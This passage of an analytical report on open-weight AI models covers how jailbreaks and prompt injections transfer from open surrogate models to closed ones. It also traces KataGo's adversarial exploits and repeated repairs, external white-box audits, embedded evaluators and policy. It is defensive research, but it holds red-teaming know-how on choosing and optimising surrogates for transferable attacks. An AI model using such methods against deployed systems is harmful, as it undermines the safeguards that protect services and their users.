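This result measures how well jailbreaks can be ranked, not how many of them transfer. Angell and colleagues calculated how often a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the surrogate than one that failed. That figure could be nearly 100% even if only a handful of the 10,329 prompts worked on the target, as long as they were the strongest ones on the surrogate. Knowing that two models are similar therefore helps an attacker choose which prompts to try, but not estimate how likely they are to work.

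The link between a jailbreak's strength on the surrogate and its transfer seems to conflict with other results. Zou and colleagues found that transfer could fall as a search continued, and Wu and colleagues' sensitive search produced prompts that were weaker on the surrogate but transferred better to every target. The results may differ because the strength comes from different sources. Among many kinds of jailbreak, one that works very well on a surrogate probably exploits a weakness that other models share. Once a search has settled on a particular prompt, further improvement may come from exploiting the surrogate's peculiarities.

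### Relatives and imitators

Zou and colleagues suggested that their attacks might have succeeded so often on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies. Angell and colleagues tested this idea with three pairs of open models from different families. In each pair, they trained one model to imitate the other's replies to harmless requests, then used the imitator as the surrogate and the original as the target.

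Training one model to imitate another made the two more similar internally. When Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. Jailbreaks also transferred better after the training in all three pairs. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because each surrogate was compared with its own earlier version. But the imitated models were open and lacked the filters of a commercial service.

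Nurlanov and colleagues' results suggest that lineage matters less than other differences between surrogates. Against GPT-3.5, Vicuna, which learned from ChatGPT, tied with Llama 3 for last place among the four single surrogates, at 51.2%, while Llama 2 and Qwen reached about 70%. Vicuna should have done best if learning from ChatGPT made a model an especially good surrogate.

A possible reason is Meade and colleagues' finding that imitation can teach a model to refuse direct requests without making it resist optimised strings. A search on an imitator may therefore stop at a string that is too weak to jailbreak the original. Angell and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because imitation can improve a surrogate and still leave it worse than one that is harder to jailbreak.

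A shared vocabulary does not explain the pattern either. Llama 2 was at least as good a surrogate for GPT-4 Turbo as Qwen and Llama 3 were, even though its vocabulary contains only 14% of GPT-4's tokens and theirs contain nearly all of them.

Evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer better between models of the same family. Hofer and colleagues' injections worked far better on other Qwen models than on closed ones. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, however, jailbreaks from Qwen2.5-14B did no better on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B than on Gemma or Mistral. They transferred best to Qwen3.5-9B and Yi-6B, which were also the most vulnerable of the six open targets to the original prompts, so the target's own weakness may have mattered more than its relationship to the surrogate.

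A more useful test would be to try attacks developed on a company's open models against the same company's closed ones. Google describes its open Gemma models as based on the research and technology behind Gemini, so attacks developed on Gemma might transfer to Gemini unusually well. Hofer and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used Qwen models, rather than Gemma, to develop their attacks on Gemini.

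### Whether stronger open models are better surrogates

Hofer and colleagues attribute the failure against GPT-5 partly to its being far more capable than the small models they used as surrogates. The best open models are now much closer in capability to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the gap was about three months.

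A smaller gap between open and closed models may help attackers. Angell and colleagues cite the hypothesis that models come to represent the world in similar ways even when their training differs. If this convergence continues as models improve, a strong open model should resemble a strong closed one more than Qwen3-4B resembles GPT-5. They also found a tighter relationship between similarity and transfer among larger models, which suggests that similarity will remain useful for predicting transfer.

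But two models with equal benchmark scores can have different weaknesses, because their safety training may differ and the closed one may have filters that the open one lacks. Differences in capability also don't explain some existing results. Qwen3-235B has almost 60 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, yet about a quarter of the transferred single-task injections worked on it. In Nurlanov and colleagues' comparison, TAP reached 40.0% on Gemini 1.5 Pro with GPT-4 as its source model, while RAILS reached 51.2% with three much weaker open models. A good attack using weak source models can evidently beat another attack using a strong one, though the methods differ, so a stronger source may still help.

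None of the experiments described here tests whether the smaller gap matters. The open surrogates that Zou, Hofer, Nurlanov, Wu and their colleagues used against closed models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models. A direct test would run the same attack on open models of different strengths, then try the resulting exploits on one closed model, with the same number of attempts for each surrogate. It would also need surrogates with similar capability but different safety training, because a newer model may be a better surrogate simply by being harder to jailbreak.

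Both such a test and the attack itself would be expensive. Universal GCG searches were already slow on Qwen3-4B. The same search on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would need many processors and far more computation, so the attackers best able to exploit a smaller gap would be those with large budgets or methods that need fewer runs.

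## Whether released weights help defenders repair exploits

An exploit does less damage if someone repairs the system quickly and the repair still works when attackers adjust to it. The longest public record of repeated repairs and attacks concerns KataGo. Between 2022 and 2024, its developers and two teams of researchers repaired it in several ways, and the researchers attacked each repaired version.

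### KataGo's first repairs

Wang and colleagues made the first repair themselves. To stop KataGo from passing too early, they let it pass only when every legal move it had left was in territory it would keep even if it passed for the rest of the game. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The rule seems to have weakened KataGo slightly. KataGo with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both examined 2,048 positions per move. But the rule blocked only one exploit, and the next adversary learned to capture circular groups.

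KataGo's developers dealt with the circular groups through a mild form of adversarial training. From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which the cyclic exploit was already under way. KataGo could learn from the results which side wins such positions, while the other games maintained its ordinary strength.

The original adversary won less and less often. Against a network released in May 2023, it won none of 50 games when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. With so few games, the true rate could be as high as 7%. When the same network played with almost no search, the adversary won 119 of 2,050 games, or about 6%.

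Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against repaired networks, about half the computation they had used to create it. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network when the network searched 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when it searched 100,000. The repair had therefore worked only against an attacker who didn't adapt. The retrained adversary still captured circular groups, but in a slightly different way.

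However, adversarial training had increased the compute needed for an attack. The original adversary had started from random weights and, after 750 GPU-days, reached a 65% win rate against the unrepaired network at the same depth of search. Wang and colleagues think that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of compute.

### A new exploit and nine rounds of repair

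Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network. One of their adversaries found a new exploit, which they call the gift attack. KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back, but can't because that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary sets this up beside a group of its own stones that should be dead, and the gift brings the group back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

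The gift adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network when the network searched 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues consider 64 enough for superhuman play. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training the network. The gift adversary did worse against deeper search, but a retrained cyclic adversary still won 65% of games against the same network at 4,096 positions per move.

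In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the cyclic adversary again, and it beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move by building larger circular groups.

The team also tried its own, more intensive repair, starting from the strongest KataGo network of 2022 and training KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the repaired KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on, and it kept beating earlier ones. But the ninth adversary still won 42% of its games against the final KataGo when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

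A real attacker would probably not have taken part in the nine rounds, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of its games against the final KataGo at 512 positions per move, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train that version. It captured circular groups, even though KataGo had trained against a series of adversaries that did the same.

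| Repaired network | Attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift adversary | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic adversary that makes larger groups | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
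| After nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

### What became harder for attackers

The nine rounds of repair helped most when KataGo searched deeply. The new adversary stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, when it won 4% of games at 4,096 positions per move. The original adversary had won 97% at that setting against the unrepaired KataGo. The repair did little when KataGo searched less. At 256 positions per move, the new adversary was winning over 60% of its games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the unrepaired network.

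The ninth adversary did much better against deep search than the new one. It may have done so because it had more than five times as much training computation, because it had practised against every intermediate version of KataGo, or both. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but Checkpoint-GCG showed that intermediate versions of a language model can help an attacker even with the same amount of computation. A developer who publishes each stage of a repair may be giving attackers easier targets to practise on.

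The effect on human attackers was uneven. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how the Go expert Kellin Pelrine tried to copy the new attacks against the December 2023 network. Pelrine beat the network with the gift exploit when it played without search, but failed in several attempts when it searched 256 and 512 positions per move. The first of the retrained cyclic attacks took Pelrine more than 20 attempts to copy at 512 positions per move, but the later one, with the larger groups, worked at 4,096 after two failures. These are single wins by one strong player, but they suggest that an attack on a more thoroughly repaired network can be easier for a person to learn.

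In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them once they were found. Tseng and colleagues still think attackers have the advantage, because an attacker needs only one exploit that the defender has missed. The cyclic attacks look to a person like small variations on one idea, but KataGo had to learn to resist them almost one at a time.

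### What outsiders contributed

Outsiders did much of the resource-intensive searching for exploits for KataGo's developers. Wang and colleagues gave game records to David Wu, KataGo's creator, for use in training, and Tseng and colleagues also disclosed their attacks. Online players found other arrangements of circular groups. As the developers added these to the training data, the share of training games that started from such positions grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent.

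The weights were more useful to outsiders for repairing KataGo than for attacking it. The attacks needed only the network's outputs, but Tseng and colleagues could not have retrained KataGo for nine rounds without its weights. Wang and colleagues also used the weights to study a repair, and found that an adversarially trained network differed from the unrepaired one mainly in the few sets of units that respond differently to circular groups. The flaw may lie in those units, but nobody has yet used this finding to make a lasting repair.

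Because the same release gave attackers their private copy, supporters and opponents of open weights can both cite this record.

### Getting a repair to users

The owner of a closed service can replace the model or put a filter in front of it, and every customer gets the change at once. The owner can also respond while an adversary is still developing an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim as an adversary learns to exploit it, but these defences cannot respond if the adversary practises on a private copy.

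The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and ask people to install it. Suppose that 20% of those still running the old version replace it each month. After *n* months, the share of the original copies still in use is

(1 − 0.2)ⁿ

which is 26% after six months and 7% after a year. Some people may never update, because they don't know about the flaw or because their product depends on the old model's behaviour.

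Users of open models can also remove filters, but how much this matters depends on who the attacker is. A user who wants harmful answers can switch off the filter on a private copy. They can also retrain the model to remove its own refusals, and Casper and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on audits that a small number of harmful examples can be enough. A company defending its agent against prompt injection, however, has good reason to keep its filters and install repairs.

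A company with skilled staff may be able to respond to a new attack faster with an open model, because it can retrain the model on the attack or add a detector without waiting for the developer. The customer of a closed service can put checks around the service but has to wait for the owner to repair the model, and can't look inside to see whether the repair removed the flaw or only blocked the published example. Operators without the skills to repair a model themselves may wait longer for a fix if the model is open.

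### The case for deeper audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a system have difficulty finding or repairing its flaws. They can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. They can find examples of failures, but no finite number of queries can rule out others. Their main way to repair the model is to train it on the failures they find, which may not fix the underlying problem.

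The paper gives the example of a model that flatters its users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor could try many conversations and find no flattery. An auditor who can read the model's activations could test whether another program can use them to distinguish users who have said they are conservative from those who have said they are liberal. If it can't, that is stronger evidence than the conversations that the model will not adjust its answers to match users' politics.

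White-box auditors can also retrain a model to reveal abilities that don't normally show. They can attack its activations directly, which may expose problems that are hard to trigger with ordinary inputs. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information from outside the model, including training data, source code and the results of internal tests.

Their claim that white-box attacks are more effective and efficient holds up well for image classifiers but is weaker for language models, where later experiments found black-box attacks that outperformed GCG. Their arguments from separate testing, retraining and the study of internals do not depend on this claim. KataGo's history supports their warning about training on known failures. It also shows that access to the weights is not enough, because KataGo's developers had them all along and still had to rely on such training.

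Developers object that audits could leak a model or their trade secrets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes this reluctance and points out that debates about access often neglect how much data and computing power auditors need. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information but regards both incidents as near misses.

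Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run white-box tests without taking a copy of the weights. Auditors could develop a test on a mock model and send it to the developer to run on the real one, or work at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those in financial auditing, would add protection. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire from each other.

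A model can sometimes be copied even when its weights are hidden. Suppose a unit multiplies two activations by secret weights and adds the results. If an auditor sees it produce 2 from the activations (1, 0) and 3 from (0, 1), the weights must be 2 and 3. An interface that gives auditors many such outputs could let them reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues say that designing a flexible and secure interface remains an open problem.

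According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), keeping the model on the developer's servers also lets the developer watch the audit. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can change how a model behaves on them without fixing the flaw. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can test it without revealing the tests to its developer.

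Another objection is the time required, particularly for on-site work. Finding the right settings to retrain a model properly can take weeks or months of experiments. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers share their code and settings so that auditors don't have to repeat these experiments.

### Selected evaluators in 2026

Developers can also give a few evaluators deeper access while keeping the weights secret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access, the deepest of which combines white-box access with comprehensive information about the model. It suggests this level for models much more capable than earlier ones, or when a deployment decision depends on the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* found in January 2026 that outside access to model internals was still very limited and depended on the developer's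 discretion.

Access increased during the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. This text can be very revealing, but it is model output rather than activations or weights.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators*. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove certain information, including details of model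 architecture. None of these terms specifically grants access to weights or activations, and an employee's tools don't necessarily provide either.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An exploit report with similar cuts might help Anthropic repair its model, but other developers would learn little about whether their own models had the same flaw.

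OpenAI announced its arrangements in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that offer assessors model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. The four organisations get different access:

| Assessor | Access to models | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and training checkpoints | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions |
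| Goodfire | Model internals | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
| METR | Outputs sampled from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Misaligned behaviour that existing tests may have missed |
| Transluce | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Of the four, only Goodfire's terms clearly include studying internals. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. Access to a checkpoint may mean only being able to run it, as in METR's terms. That is still more than someone who downloads a finished open model usually gets, since most developers do not publish their checkpoints.

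The assessors work under tight limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI, and it says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

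OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. The researcher Sydney Von Arx criticised the narrow scope in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

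These evaluators mostly look for misaligned behaviour and weaknesses in a company's own tests, so their work overlaps only partly with the search for exploits. But they have an advantage over people who download open weights because they can work before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

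Early testing is especially valuable when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because later repairs won't reach every copy. But a few invited teams can't replace the many more people who can examine a published model without permission. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that competition is making companies less open about their models, but that users of open models can evaluate them independently.

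### How governments have treated open weights

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the first major American government report on open weights in July 2024. The agency assessed their marginal risks and benefits, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

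In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The next administration abandoned the rule in May, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models to promote innovation, research and American influence. The plan left the decision to release a model to its developer.

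The European Union's AI Act exempts many open-source general-purpose models from some of its documentation requirements. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These obligations took effect in August 2025.

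California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a computing threshold. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and makes no general exception for open weights. Companies including Anthropic have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

None of these measures bases its requirements on how much faster people find exploits with the weights, how often those exploits transfer or how well repairs hold. The NTIA's call for more evidence comes closest, and the European requirement to test models against attacks could produce some of it. Computing thresholds are meant to identify capable models, but capability is a poor guide to whether a model has exploits. Training KataGo took less than a fiftieth of the computation set by the European threshold, even assuming its processors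 ran at peak speed throughout, yet it remained exploitable after several repairs.
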